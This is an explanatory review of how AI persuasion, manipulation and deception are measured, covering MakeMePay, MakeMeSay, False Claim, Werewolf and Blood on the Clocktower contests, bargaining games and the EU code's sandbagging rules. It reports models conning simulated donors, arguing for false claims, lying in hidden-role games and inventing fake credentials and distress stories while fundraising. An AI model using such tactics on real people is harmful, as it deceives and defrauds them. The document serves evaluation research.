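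OpenAI developed MakeMePay and MakeMeSay and used them in its safety testing. In MakeMePay, one model plays a con artist, and the other has just received $100 and is told to be rational about spending it. OpenAI ran 1,000 conversations for each model playing the con artist, with GPT-4o as the recipient, and reported how often GPT-4o paid and what share of the available money it gave away.

Ranking models by how often they receive a payment can produce a different winner than ranking them by how much of the money they take. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card*, from February 2025, reports that GPT-4.5 received a payment in 57% of conversations, more often than any other model tested. It succeeded by making modest requests, for as little as $2 or $3. At $3 each, 57 donations in 100 conversations would bring in $171 of a possible $10,000. Another OpenAI model, deep research, received fewer payments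 but took 21% of the money. An evaluator worried about scams that target huge numbers of people might care more about how often a model receives a payment, while one worried about large individual losses might care more about how much it takes.

In MakeMeSay, the persuader has a secret codeword, such as "crate", and tries to get the persuadee to say it in conversation. The persuadee learns about the game only at the end, when it has to guess the word. The persuader wins if the persuadee says the word first and can't identify it afterwards. A persuader that says the codeword first breaks the rules.

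This requires planning and concealment, but the other player doesn't have to believe anything new or give anything up. OpenAI reports that GPT-4.5 won 72% of its games against GPT-4o, while deep research, which had taken the most money in MakeMePay, won only 24%. A model that does well at one kind of simulated manipulation evidently may not do well at another.

Small samples are a risk in MakeMeSay because each game is either won or not. When the UK AI Security Institute reproduced the test with GPT-4o, the model won 7 of 20 games, or 35%. The institute rightly considers this comparable to OpenAI's figure of 30% from 1,600 games, but the 95% interval for 7 wins in 20 runs from about 15% to 59%, so a very wide range of results would also have looked comparable. The smaller run is more useful for showing how the model failed. In four of the 13 games it did not win, it said the codeword first,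 and in three the persuadee noticed what it was doing.

### How far the tests agree

If all these tests measured one general ability to persuade, they should rank models in roughly the same order. Dementaviciute and colleagues tested whether they do, using models ranging from Llama 3.2 3B, a small 2024 model, to Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6-Sol, both from 2026.

The researchers first checked whether each test was internally consistent. They randomly split its items into two halves, ranked the models on each half and compared the rankings, repeating this 100 times. Eight of the tests had reliabilities between 0.82 and 0.99, where 1 is perfect. Mislead Debate reached only 0.74, so they left it out of most of the analysis. Its lower reliability was apparently due to their limit of 512 tokens (a few hundred words) per message.

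The models' rankings stayed fairly similar when the researchers changed the judge or the persuadee. Claude Haiku 4.5, as a second judge, ranked the models almost exactly as GPT-4o did on two tests (rank correlations of at least 0.97) and fairly similarly on a third (0.73). When the researchers used it as a second persuadee on two tests, the correlations with the original rankings were 0.77 and 0.83. These results are reassuring, but both checks replaced one language model with another. The researchers compared the judge's verdicts with people's on only one test, Rationale, where the verdicts agreed 77% of the time.

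The eight reliable tests ranked the fifteen models differently. The average rank correlation between pairs of tests was 0.25, and the highest was 0.73. At a correlation of 0.25, a model's places in two rankings typically differ by about five, compared with about six if the rankings were unrelated.

Random error can make two tests look less alike than they are. The standard correction divides the correlation between them by the square root of the product of their reliabilities:

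corrected correlation = *r* / √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

Correcting for random error in two tests with reliabilities of 0.9 raises a correlation of 0.25 to 0.25 / 0.9, or 0.28. The average correlation over all pairs rose only to 0.29, so random error explains very little of the disagreement.

The little agreement there was came mostly from the weaker models. The average correlation was 0.35 among the ten models that the researchers ran on their own computers. It was 0.00 among the five they accessed through the companies' services and treat as the frontier models (Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6-Sol, Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Mistral Medium 3.5). Five models are very few for comparing rankings, and another five might have produced more agreement. But nothing in the results suggests that the tests can reliably order the most capable models, the ones regulators care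 about. Seven different models came first across the nine tests, so most developers could find a test that made their model look either very persuasive or quite harmless.

The kind of task seems to explain part of the pattern. The five tests of rational persuasion had an average correlation of 0.56 with one another, while the three reliable tests of manipulation averaged 0.03 with one another and 0.06 with the rational persuasion tests. Claude Fable 5.1 was in the top two on four of the five rational persuasion tests and in the bottom two on all three manipulation tests. But there were only eight tests, and the researchers tried grouping them in eighteen ways, so a gap of this size could be due to chance.

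### When a model declines to persuade

Claude Fable 5.1 came near the bottom on manipulation because it refused every game of MakeMeSay and nearly every conversation in MakeMePay. When Dementaviciute and colleagues excluded refusals and empty replies instead of scoring them as zero, the average correlation between the tests rose from 0.25 to 0.34. More than half of this increase came from Claude Fable 5.1 on MakeMeSay.

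OpenAI had not expected models to refuse to play MakeMeSay. In 2024 it listed one advantage of the test as being that telling a model to play a game breaks no policy. A test that once measured only ability can therefore start to measure willingness when developers change how they train their models.

Some refusals are harder to detect. In False Claim, the model has to write paragraphs supporting false answers to 120 factual questions, using each of eleven persuasion strategies for every question, for a total of 1,320 paragraphs. GPT-5.6-Sol almost never refused outright, but in 64% of its paragraphs it corrected the false claim instead of defending it. Of the paragraphs that argued for the claim, 91% led the persuadee to give the false answer.

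| GPT-5.6-Sol's paragraphs | Number | False answer accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected the claim | 845 | 0 (counted as failures) |
| Argued for the claim | 475 | 432 (91%) |
| All | 1,320 | 432 (33%) |

The overall figure is the share of paragraphs that argued as asked multiplied by their success rate, or 0.36 × 0.91 ≈ 0.33. It is approximate because the persuadee may sometimes give the false answer even after reading a correction.

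The 33% measures how often someone who asks the released model for a misleading paragraph will get one that works. The 91% is closer to a measure of how dangerous the model would be if it always complied, for example because someone had bypassed its safety training. Neither is a better measure of persuasiveness in general, and giving only one of them would mislead most readers.

The difference is large enough to reverse a ranking. EXAONE 4.0.1, a 32-billion-parameter model from the Korean company LG, declined only 12% of the paragraphs, the lowest share of any model. If the rest had succeeded at the fifteen models' median rate of 63%, it would have scored about 55% overall. It would look far more persuasive than GPT-5.6-Sol, although its paragraphs worked much less often. Claude Fable 5.1 declined 84%, so it could not have scored much above 16% even if all its other paragraphs had succeeded.

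The practical risk may be higher than even the lower figure, because people can ask again. If GPT-5.6-Sol had an independent 64% chance of correcting the claim on each attempt, someone who asked five times would have an 89% chance of getting at least one paragraph with the requested argument (1 − 0.64⁵). But the model may correct some claims every time and others never, in which case asking again would help much less.

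The 91% also needs some caution, because GPT-5.6-Sol wrote only some of the paragraphs as asked, and it may have complied more often when the claims were easy to believe. A fairer test of ability would use a version of the model without safety training, so that it argued for all of the claims. Evaluators could also compare models only on claims that all of them defended, although there may be few of these. Still, Dementaviciute and colleagues found that counting only the paragraphs that argued as asked raised False Claim's average correlation with the other tests from −0.26 to 0.38.

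Some evaluators directly measure a model's willingness to persuade people on harmful topics. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that records whether a model attempts to persuade, whatever the effect. Only the persuader's text is scored, so the test doesn't depend on a simulated persuadee behaving like a person. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* adds that an attempt which seems to fail may still create doubt or reach a more vulnerable audience, and that on the most serious criminal topics even a low success rate could do great harm. An update, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026), found that recent GPT and Claude models almost never complied on extreme topics, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. The test doesn't measure how good a model is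 at persuading, so it complements a test of success but can't replace one.

### Persuasiveness or general capability

A more capable model will usually write better arguments, so a persuasion test may mostly measure general capability. To check this, Dementaviciute and colleagues gave all fifteen models 300 questions from MMLU-Pro, the exam that Cao and Zhao turned into debates, and 541 prompts that test how well a model follows instructions. They put each model's two scores on a common scale, ranked the models by the average, and compared that ranking with each persuasion ranking.

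| Test | Type | Rank correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective Opinion | Rational persuasion | 0.90 |
| Rationale | Rational persuasion | 0.65 |
| Reduce Meat | Rational persuasion | 0.63 |
| Rewrite Text | Rational persuasion | 0.58 |
| Benign Request | Rational persuasion | 0.50 |
| MakeMeSay | Manipulation | 0.58 |
| MakeMePay | Manipulation | −0.04 |
| False Claim | Manipulation | −0.57 |

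Models seldom refuse to argue for an ordinary opinion or improve a text, so scores on these tasks mostly reflect skill, and more capable models tend to score higher. On manipulation tests, some of the most capable models decline, which lowers their scores. The effect is clearest in False Claim, where more capable models declined more often (a rank correlation of 0.76). Scores on MakeMeSay, also a manipulation test, still rise with capability, perhaps because Claude Fable 5.1 was the only model that refused it on a large scale.

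If two tests both follow capability, they will agree with each other even if they have nothing else in common. A partial correlation shows how much agreement remains once capability is removed. If *r*₁₂ is the correlation between two tests, and *r*₁ and *r*₂ are their correlations with capability, the formula is

partial correlation = (*r*₁₂ − *r*₁ × *r*₂) / √((1 − *r*₁²) × (1 − *r*₂²))

Capability alone accounts for the correlation of 0.56 between Subjective Opinion and Reduce Meat. Their correlations with capability are 0.90 and 0.63, which multiply to about 0.57, so their agreement isn't evidence that they measure anything in common besides capability. False Claim and Reduce Meat have a correlation of −0.11, but we would expect −0.36 from their correlations with capability (−0.57 and 0.63). Controlling for capability leaves a positive correlation of 0.39.

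A test that correlates highly with capability can still be valid, since real persuasion presumably takes some intelligence too. But the test adds limited information, because anyone who already has a model's exam results can largely predict its place on Subjective Opinion. Dementaviciute and colleagues also point to a large study with people in which bigger models were more persuasive, but mostly because they were better at basics such as staying on topic. If a new model scores higher than its predecessor on such a test, the result may show only that the new model is generally better.

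### How much depends on the listener

All of these comparisons hold the listener fixed. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues, October 2026) varied both speaker and listener. Seven openly available models labelled short texts, for example as sarcastic or literal, and explained their choices. When two models disagreed, the listener received the speaker's label and explanation alongside its own and chose again.

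The researchers repeated each step ten times because a model may give different answers to the same question. Suppose a listener calls a text sarcastic in 2 of 10 runs, then in 9 of 10 after reading another model's argument that the text is sarcastic. Its probability of giving that answer has risen by 0.7, from 0.2 to 0.9. The influence score is the average of such shifts over many texts, where 0 means no effect and 1 means the largest possible effect.

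Most scores among the four largest models were above 0.5, so a single message often changed a listener's answer. The size of the shift depended more on the listener than on the speaker. Listeners' average scores had a standard deviation of 0.19 across models and tasks, compared with 0.10 for speakers, which makes the variance among listeners about 3.6 times as large.

Confident listeners and large listeners could still be persuaded. Gemma 27B gave the same answer all ten times for 99.95% of the texts in the sarcasm task, but its average shift on that task was 0.89. Its consistency probably reflected a bias toward one label more than an assessment of each text, since it gave about 92% of the texts the same label although only about half deserved it. In two of the three model families tested, small models influenced larger ones about as much as larger ones influenced them. In 7% to 15% of exchanges,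 depending on the task, the listener shifted further toward its original answer.

These shifts may have little to do with good arguments. When Laustsen and colleagues showed only the labels, without explanations, Qwen 72B's influence on Llama 70B fell only from 0.53 to 0.45, and Llama's influence on Qwen rose from 0.13 to 0.53. It rose further, to 0.76, when Qwen could see Llama's answer and explanation but not its own. So a small change in what the prompt includes can make a resistant model very easy to influence.

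*Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) found a similar effect when models were shown only wrong answers to questions they had first answered correctly. Gemma 2 9B abandoned its correct answer 42% of the time when the wrong answers had no stated source, and 63% of the time when they were attributed to experts. Much of what looks like social influence therefore doesn't require another speaker.

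Trials with people use an active control to separate the effect of an argument from a general readiness to change answers, and tests with simulated persuadees need one too. A simple control is to show the persuadee the opposing answer with no argument for it. Without such a control, a test can exaggerate the argument's effect, though it can still rank persuaders, since they all benefit equally from a gullible persuadee. If the persuadee is so gullible that every persuader succeeds, the test can't rank them either.

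Laustsen and colleagues used fairly old models, compressed to run on less hardware, and a single exchange about how to label a text. Their results apply more to teams of AI agents than to political opinions. But newer models also conform to others' answers. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, for the kind of conformity to a group that the psychologist Solomon Asch studied in people. On the questions with the largest effect, the share of answers matching the group's rose by 22 percentage points with one other participant and by 49 with ten. When the group's answer was far-fetched, no model's share changed by more than 2 points.

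It is still largely unclear whether simulated persuadees respond as people do. According to Dementaviciute and colleagues, researchers have compared only some of the automated tests with human results. Agreement was strong for tests that score the arguments themselves, but mixed for tests that measure changes in belief or behaviour, which rely on a simulated persuadee. *Ψ-Bench* (2026) proposes improving simulated persuadees by giving them individual personalities, because different people find different things persuasive. That seems sensible, but the meat test shows that a persona can change which model wins, so evaluators would need to check the personas against real people first.

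### Persuasion scores and the EU code

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess several risks before releasing a highly capable model. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* defines one of these, harmful manipulation, as strategically distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. Its particular concerns are multi-turn conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect.

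None of the nine tests comes very close to this. MakeMeSay has many turns and a target who doesn't know they are being persuaded, but getting someone to say "crate" doesn't distort anything important. False Claim involves planting a false belief, but with a single paragraph. Because the definition includes persuasion as well as deception, a company that ran only manipulation tests would miss part of the risk, including the part on which the most capable models score highest.

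The code handles refusals better than much of the research does. It requires companies to minimise the risk that a test underestimates a model's abilities, including because the model deliberately performs badly ("sandbagging"). Evaluators must have access to the version with the fewest safety measures, such as a "helpful-only" model that has not been trained to refuse. They must also have enough engineering support to find refusals that lower the estimate. Under these rules, Claude Fable 5.1's score of zero on MakeMeSay would be evidence about its safeguards, and its developer would still have to find out how well it could play.

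Companies must also tell regulators how they scored each test, provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs, and compare the risk with safeguards in place with the risk when evaluators draw out the model's full abilities. For GPT-5.6-Sol, this would mean reporting both figures, ideally using a helpful-only model for the second. OpenAI was already publishing some results in this form in 2024. In its MakeMePay test, o1 received payments in 24% of conversations before safety training and 27% after it, a difference that could be due to chance. Training that made models refuse other requests had apparently done little to stop o1 from playing a con artist in this test.

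The code lets companies choose any tests that are appropriate and up to date. This is a weakness because the tests disagree so much about the most capable models that a company could pick one on which its model scores low without breaking any rule. Regulators could reduce the problem by asking for several tests, including at least one of rational persuasion and one of manipulation, with the same persuadee for every model and a separate count of refusals. The code does have a partial safeguard. A company can treat a new model as no riskier than an older one only if the new model scores no higher on tests of both the specific risk and general capability, so a more capable model would not qualify just by refusing to manipulate.

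Developers are still working out which results should worry them. Google DeepMind (2026) has introduced an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation, meant to identify models that could be misused to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and cause severe harm. Anthropic reports that a helpful-only version of Claude Mythos 5.1 scored within the range associated with the company's own threshold on a test of running online influence campaigns. It adds that the targets were simulated and that the test appears saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the maximum to separate strong models. OpenAI said in early 2025 that it was reconsidering its persuasion tests because real influence operations often depend on repeated exposure or emotional reliance. A language model standing in for a listener can't show either effect if it forgets everything after each conversation.

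## Scoring games of deception and bargaining

Unlike a debate, a game such as Werewolf needs no judge. It also gives the players private information and a strong reason to lie. A werewolf will probably lose if the villagers identify it, so the villagers have to doubt everything they hear. A debater can win without hiding anything, and everyone already knows which side the debater is on.

The rules settle which side won, but not how much credit each player deserves. Most of the difficulty in scoring these games lies there.

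### A night and a day in Werewolf

Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions, run Game Arena, a public contest where language models play against one another. It began with chess. On 2 February 2026, Kelly (2026) announced in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that the contest was adding poker and Werewolf, partly as a safe way to test how well models deceive and notice deception. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules and scoring.

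Eight players take part: two werewolves and a village of six, made up of a seer, a doctor and four ordinary villagers. (Some versions of Werewolf add a third side, but this one has two.)

At night, the doctor chooses someone to protect, the seer learns one player's role, and the werewolves vote in turn on whom to kill. If the werewolves disagree, nobody dies. In the morning, a moderator announces any death and reveals the dead player's role. The survivors speak in turn, up to twice each, and then vote one after another on whom to exile. If the vote is tied, nobody is exiled. The village wins by exiling both werewolves, and the werewolves win once as many werewolves as villagers remain.

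Suppose the seer finds a werewolf on the first night. If the seer announces this the next morning, the village can exile the werewolf at once, but the other werewolf knows whom to kill. The accused can also claim to be the real seer and accuse the seer in return, and everyone else has to decide whom to believe.

Before each move, the software gives the model a log of everything its player has seen and a reminder that the team's victory matters more than its own survival. The model writes private reasoning along with its move or public statement. If it keeps replying in a form the software can't read, it loses that turn but stays in the game.

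### Balancing the sides

Under the usual rules for eight players, the village wins too easily. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro play all eight seats in 500 games under each of four sets of rules.

| Rules | Village wins |
|---|---|
| Standard (a tied vote eliminates someone at random) | 73.4% |
| The doctor can't protect itself | 72.4% |
| Also, ties eliminate no one and the speaking and voting order is fixed | 60.6% |
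| Also, the order rotates and the doctor can't protect the same player two nights running | 56.7% |

They attribute the imbalance to one strategy, in which the seer reveals itself immediately and the doctor protects it every night. But only the last set of rules prevents this, and the village's win rate then fell by 3.9 points, which could be due to chance with samples of this size. The biggest fall came one step earlier, when the rules on ties and speaking order changed. The tie rule may therefore affect the balance more than the doctor does, although the speaking order changed in the same step.

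Any such balance also depends on who is playing. A model that lies badly would make the same rules look generous to the village.

### Credit for one player

No set of rules makes the sides exactly even, so an evaluator should compare each model's win rate with the average for its role. If werewolves win 60% of all games in a contest, the village wins 40%. A model that wins 60% of its games as a werewolf is average in that role, and one that wins 50% of its games as a villager is ten percentage points above average.

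Here are two models that have each played 100 games, but in different roles:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate as werewolf (average 60%) | 60% | 65% |
| Win rate as villager (average 40%) | 50% | 40% |
| Games as werewolf | 20 | 60 |
| Games as villager | 80 | 40 |
| Total wins | 52 | 55 |

Model B has more wins because it was a werewolf more often. Model A matches the average as a werewolf and beats it by 10 points as a villager, while model B beats the average by 5 points as a werewolf and matches it as a villager. If the two roles count equally, A is 5 points above average overall and B is 2.5. The evaluator should also publish the separate role scores, since a company worried about deception will care more about the werewolf score.

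The effect of team-mates is harder to correct for. A villager can reason perfectly and still lose because the other five exile the seer. Shuffling the teams gives every model good and bad partners, but this takes many games. After 100 games as a villager, a 50% win rate has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, as large as model A's whole advantage.

### The Game Arena standings

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues rate models by turning the comparison into another game. Two imaginary players each choose a model and a third chooses a role. If *v* is a model's win rate in the chosen role, the player who chose model A scores

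*v*(A, role) − *v*(B, role)

and the player who chose model B scores the opposite. The third player scores the size of the gap, whichever model is ahead. If A wins 60% of its games as seer and B wins 52%, choosing seer earns the third player 8 points. If both win 45% as doctor, choosing doctor earns nothing. The third player therefore favours roles that separate the models.

A computer then finds a correlated equilibrium, which is a stable mix of choices, spread over as many models and roles as possible. A model's rating is its average result against the models and roles in that mix. The best model scores close to zero, presumably because the mix consists mostly of strong opponents.

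These are the standings after 31,472 games, published in September 2026, along with Elo ratings from the same games:

| Model | Equilibrium rating | 95% interval | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.10% | −0.01% to 0.21% | 151 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | −0.36% | −0.67% to −0.05% | 124 |
| GPT-5.2 | −1.12% | −1.72% to −0.52% | 122 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.31% | −1.98% to −0.64% | 110 |
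| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −3.67% | −4.33% to −3.01% | 96 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | −5.23% | −6.05% to −4.41% | 50 |
| Grok 4 | −5.28% | −6.17% to −4.39% | 39 |
| GPT-5 mini | −6.78% | −7.93% to −5.63% | 0 |

The method shrinks gaps between models whose results vary a lot before it computes the percentages, so they are not plain differences in win rate. The Elo ratings are easier to interpret: a gap of 151 points means that when Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 mini are on opposite sides, Gemini's side wins about 70% of the time. In chess on the same platform, the gap between them is 800 points, which corresponds to a win rate of about 99%. Models probably differ more in chess skill than in social skill, but six other players also influence every Werewolf result.

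The order of the eight models is fairly secure, because both methods produce it and the full set of games has no loops like those that can distort debate ratings. But when the researchers drew random samples of only 1,000 games, they found about two loops per sample. They could easily have concluded from a smaller contest that Werewolf skill can't be ranked at all.

Scores by role show where a model is weak. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning both did badly as seer, perhaps because they couldn't share the seer's information without attracting suspicion. The researchers also estimated how a team's win rate changes when one model replaces another. Adding Gemini 3 Pro helped every team in every role, while the effect of adding Claude Sonnet 4.5 depended on the role and on which model it replaced.

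Simpler measures are less useful. Key roles such as the seer survived about half the time whichever model played them. Survival can also be a poor goal, because a seer may help the team by dying. Every model scored close to the maximum on a measure of successful voting, but players tend to vote with the group to avoid standing out, so a vote is weak evidence of what a model has worked out.

*Beyond Survival* (2025) instead compares models' speeches and votes with those of the winning side in more than 100 hours of recorded human games. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026), evaluators score whole games without knowing which version of the model they are watching, and are told not to give high marks just because its side won. Both methods can give credit for good play in a lost game, but the second is again subject to the problems of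 judging.

All eight models in the standings date from February 2026 or earlier, and much stronger ones have appeared since. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents Game Arena's newer ranking, which covers 39 models on ten games. Gemini 4 Carbon is first, but the ten games don't include Werewolf, and its lead may not carry over because rankings differ between games. For example, Gemini 3 Pro, the best model at Werewolf, lost money at poker.

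### Telling lies and spotting them

Even a win rate by role combines several skills. A werewolf has to choose victims as well as lie, and a villager who spots a lie still has to convince the others. In *WOLF* (2025), Agarwal, Rana and colleagues tried to measure deception and detection directly. In 100 simulated games with 7,230 statements, each speaker privately rated the honesty of its own statement, and every other player rated how deceptive it seemed. The researchers classed the deceptive statements as omission, distortion, fabrication or misdirection.

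Werewolves made deceptive statements in 31% of their turns. This measures how often they lied, but not how well. A good liar tells the truth most of the time, and a werewolf who never lies can still play very well by avoiding suspicion. A score for deception should therefore also include the listeners' reactions. Average suspicion of werewolves rose slowly as the games went on, from about 52% to over 60%, while suspicion of villagers and the doctor settled at 44% to 46%.

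The detection results are harder to interpret. When players called a statement deceptive, they were right 71% to 73% of the time, yet their overall accuracy was only about 52%. For both figures to describe the same statements, at least 48% of the statements would have to be deceptive, and even the werewolves lied in only 31% of their turns. The two figures probably come from different ways of counting. The labels also depend on speakers admitting their lies in their private notes, so a model that didn't admit them there would look honest.

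There is still a strong case for scoring lying and lie detection separately, because a model that lies well but believes everyone can have the same overall record as one that is average at both. In *SocialGym*, He, Zhou and Sap (2026) ran ten models through 22 social games and found that the rankings changed with the side a model played. Half of the models gave away their own side's secret in two games that depend on keeping it. In most of the hidden-role games, the smallest models were not reliably better than chance at voting for the hidden opponents.

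### Fluent talk and poor strategy

*Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game* (Bauer, 2026) uses Secret Hitler, a game in which a liberal majority faces a hidden group of fascists. Players vote on governments, which then pass liberal or fascist policies. Bauer proposes three metrics. Role Identification Accuracy measures how well players work out one another's roles, Deception Retention Rate measures how well a deceiver stays hidden, and Game State Impact Rate measures how much a player's actions help its own side.

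Bauer compared language models with simple rule-based programs and with records of human games. The programs voted as human experts would have 86.7% of the time, while Llama 3.1 70B did so 59.7% of the time. Votes on a government are yes or no, so guessing would match the experts about half the time if their votes split evenly. The model could hold a plausible conversation about the game but voted only slightly better than chance.

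As fascists, the models had negative impact scores, meaning their actions tended to hurt their own side. Their games were about 40% shorter than human ones, which Bauer attributes to failed deceptions. Prompting the models to reason step by step or giving them a memory didn't help, and win rates in fascist roles fell by as much as 23.2%.

The best models of late 2026 are clearly capable of complex manipulation over many turns. Bauer concludes that current models are ineffective at it, which may be true of Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model. In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, Patel (2026) spent about $20,000 on 386 games of Blood on the Clocktower, a more complicated relative of Werewolf. In one game, copies of GPT-6 Astra played the evil team. Their leader, the Demon, claimed to be an Investigator, a good role that receives clues about who is evil. An evil team-mate whose power would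 still work after death privately suggested that the Demon accuse him. The good players executed the team-mate, and one of them used a special power to confirm that he had been evil. The Demon became the most trusted player, and the evil team won.

Patel chose that game because it was impressive, but the results also show rapid improvement. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, rated about 430 Elo points above Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, which means it would win about 92% of their games. Each side consisted entirely of copies of one model, which makes the gaps larger than in Game Arena's mixed teams, where a weak team-mate can hide a strong player's skill. The results also don't show how well GPT-6 Astra would conspire with a different model or a person, who might not spot the same plan.

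### The MindGames arena

Patel and Game Arena tested models largely as their developers released them. In the MindGames competition, held at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2025, teams could train their models and build software around them. The organisers and participants describe the results in *MINDGAMES* (2026). In total, 76 teams submitted 944 agents for four games:

- Colonel Blotto, in which two players secretly divide troops between battlefields
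- a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, in which players talk before choosing to cooperate or defect
- Codenames, in which one team-mate gives one-word clues and the other guesses words
- Secret Mafia, a six-player relative of Werewolf

Secret Mafia had its own ranking, and the other three games shared one. Each ranking had a division for openly available models with fewer than 9 billion parameters and another with no size limit. Teams could improve their agents during an open first stage. The organisers then froze the entries, reset the ratings and ran a final stage, with at least 50 games for each agent in Secret Mafia and 30 in each of the others. The rating system, TrueSkill, estimates each agent's skill and the uncertainty of that estimate, and adjusts the skill estimate more after a surprising result.

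In the small-model division, four of the six leading entries used models trained on game records. In the open division, five of the six instead used stronger models with good prompts and supporting software. The exception, from a team called In2AI, used a trained 8-billion-parameter model and won the three-game ranking in both divisions, finishing ahead of an entry based on GPT-5.

Adding components without training the model often made agents worse. One team's win rate fell from 25% to 16.7% when it added a layer for memory and deduction, then rose to 45% after it trained the model on a stronger model's games. The lack of training may also explain why memory didn't help in Bauer's study. Improvements mostly helped the uninformed side. Another team raised its win rate as the uninformed villagers from 16% to 60%, while its win rate as the mafia stayed between 88% and 96%.

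The best agents also avoided illegal moves, which undermines part of the ranking. In the final stage, 50.3% of Secret Mafia games contained at least one error, such as trying to protect a player who was already dead. So did 38.6% of Codenames games, where agents gave clues that revealed the hidden words. Errors occurred in 8.5% of Colonel Blotto games and in no Prisoner's Dilemma games.

Suppose an agent never makes an error and wins half of its properly completed games. If its opponents forfeit 30% of the time, its win rate will be 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.50 = 65%, and it will look skilled. The organisers conclude that the Secret Mafia ranking partly rewarded agents for surviving other players' errors. *A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation* addresses this problem in two-player games by using one score for avoiding failures and another for winning games that finish properly.

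A model may also score well on a game only because it has practised that game in training. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) trains models on wins and losses in Werewolf and two similar games, then tests them on three others. Evaluators who want to measure general skill should likewise test models on games left out of training.

### Asking for money and keeping it

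*AREG* (Sakhawat, Sadab and Fahim, 2026) tests how well models persuade and resist persuasion in a contest over money. One model plays a friendly fundraiser or salesperson and has ten turns to get as much as it can. The other has $100, supposedly from a lottery win, and tries to keep it. A third model, Grok 4.1 Fast, acts as arbiter and counts only explicit, immediate and unconditional promises to pay. The setup resembles OpenAI's MakeMePay, but in *AREG* every model plays both parts and gets a separate rating for each.

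Eight models played 280 games, so each was the persuader 35 times and the defender 35 times.

| Model | Persuasion rating | Resistance rating | Games in which it gave nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1392 | 1694 | 65.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1390 | 1646 | 42.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1415 | 1644 | 45.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1405 | 1620 | 28.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1428 | 1609 | 20.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1393 | 1600 | 11.4% |
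| Qwen3 Next 80B | 1354 | 1550 | 8.6% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 1357 | 1502 | 5.7% |

DeepSeek V3.2 ranked first at persuading and fifth at resisting, while GPT-5.2 had the reverse ranks. The rank correlation between the two skills was 0.33. Sakhawat and colleagues conclude that they are separate abilities, but eight models are too few to establish that. The 95% interval for the correlation runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.8, so the skills could be strongly related. The persuasion ratings also span only 74 points, compared with 192 for resistance, so a few lucky games could reorder most of the persuaders. Measuring both skills is still sensible, because evaluators can't infer from a persuasion score which models are easy to exploit.

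Every model's resistance rating was higher than its persuasion rating, by 216 points on average. This defensive advantage depends on what the scoring counts as a draw. A persuader who gets $50 of the $100 scores 0.5, the same as a draw in chess, and one who gets $30 scores 0.3, which counts as a poor result. If the ratings had settled, a gap of 216 points would correspond to an average payment of about $22. The defenders did keep most of their money, but regularly getting $22 from strangers in ten messages would probably be a good result for a fundraiser.

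Persuaders who made at least three requests succeeded 61.4% of the time, compared with 22.2% for those who made a single large one. Asking gradually may well work better, but the models chose their own tactics, so some of the extra requests could be a result of success. A persuader who has just received $10 has a reason to ask again, while one who meets firm resistance may give up. An evaluator would have to assign the tactics at random to test whether asking gradually works better.

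The same caution applies to defence. Asking for verification, such as the fundraiser's credentials, had a correlation of 0.38 with keeping the money. Open refusal had a correlation of −0.14, perhaps because models refused most when they were already under pressure. Longer messages from the persuader went with slightly smaller payments (a correlation of −0.10), though that could be chance. In the trial by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, long, detailed messages seemed to work better on people, but there is no sign of that advantage here.

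The models refused instructions to act as a scammer, but in the friendly role of fundraiser they invented identities, credentials and stories of distress. An evaluator who used only the scammer prompt would record a refusal and miss the deception.

### When both sides can gain

In *AREG*, every dollar one side gains is a dollar the other loses. In most bargaining, though, both parties benefit from a deal, so a score based only on who did better can reward the wrong behaviour.

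In one of Plomecka and colleagues' ten games, two models bargain over how to divide a set of items. Each model values the items differently, and neither can see the other's values. They exchange messages and offers, and both get nothing if they don't agree. To combine the results with those from chess and the other games, the researchers record each bargain as a win, a draw or a loss, presumably by comparing what the two models got. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 drew 12 of their 22 bargaining games, but the record doesn't show whether they divided the items equally or failed to reach a deal in those games.

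Two hypothetical negotiators each play ten games. The first reaches nine deals, each worth 8 points to itself and 9 to its partner. The second demands more, so it reaches only three deals, each worth 10 points to itself and 5 to its partner.

| | First negotiator | Second negotiator |
|---|---|---|
| Deals | 9 | 3 |
| Wins, draws, losses | 0, 1, 9 | 3, 7, 0 |
| Score, with a draw as half a win | 5% | 65% |
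| Total points earned | 72 | 30 |
| Total points earned by partners | 81 | 15 |

The first negotiator earned more than twice as much as the second, and most people would rather have it negotiate for them, but a ranking by wins puts the second far ahead. Evaluations of bargaining should therefore report how often a model reaches a deal and what the deals are worth to each side.

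## Testing whether a model understands its opponent

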